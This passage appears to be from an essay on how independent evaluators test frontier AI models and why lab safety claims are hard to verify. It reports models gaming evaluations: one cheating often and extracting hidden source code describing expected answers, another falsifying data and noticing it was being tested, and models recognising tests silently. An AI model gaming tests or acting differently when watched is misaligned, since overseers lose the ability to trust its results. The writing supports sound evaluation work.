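These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and their actual practice could be better or worse. Some of the rules have changed since 2025. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

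Outsiders have had trouble checking the evidence even when a laboratory gives an independent evaluator access to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could list important evidence it wasn't able to discuss, so readers know that some is missing.

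More access doesn't guarantee a clear result either. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. The model cheated so often that the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.

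Advanced models may behave differently when they detect a test, whether a laboratory or an outsider runs it. Apollo found mentions of being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because its testing time was so short.

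A model can also recognize a test without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often do so. He agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't distorting the results much yet, but expected later models to recognize tests more often and mention it less. A model as weak as Plover is probably less likely to recognize a test silently, so its results may be easier to interpret in this respect.

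OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing results that make them look bad. OpenAI included AISI's findings in Astra's system card and acknowledged that the model had become harder to monitor. It also corrected some health scores 19 days after the release because it had misconfigured the test. But it released Astra despite the monitoring problem, based on its own judgment that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions.

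A ten-day purchased test is still less thorough than a frontier laboratory's own testing. But a laboratory can be very good at finding flaws and still give outsiders little reason to trust its conclusions. Small developers should copy how laboratories look for problems, especially testing repeatedly and testing model versions without safeguards, but they don't need to copy the secrecy.

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's count of 34 serious cases, because the tasks came from OpenAI's own employees. If Plover's startup reports that 8 percent of 500 malware requests succeeded, it can share those requests with a university group that has downloaded the same file. The group could rerun them in an evening. If it measured 20 percent with the same settings and judge, the startup would need to explain the difference.
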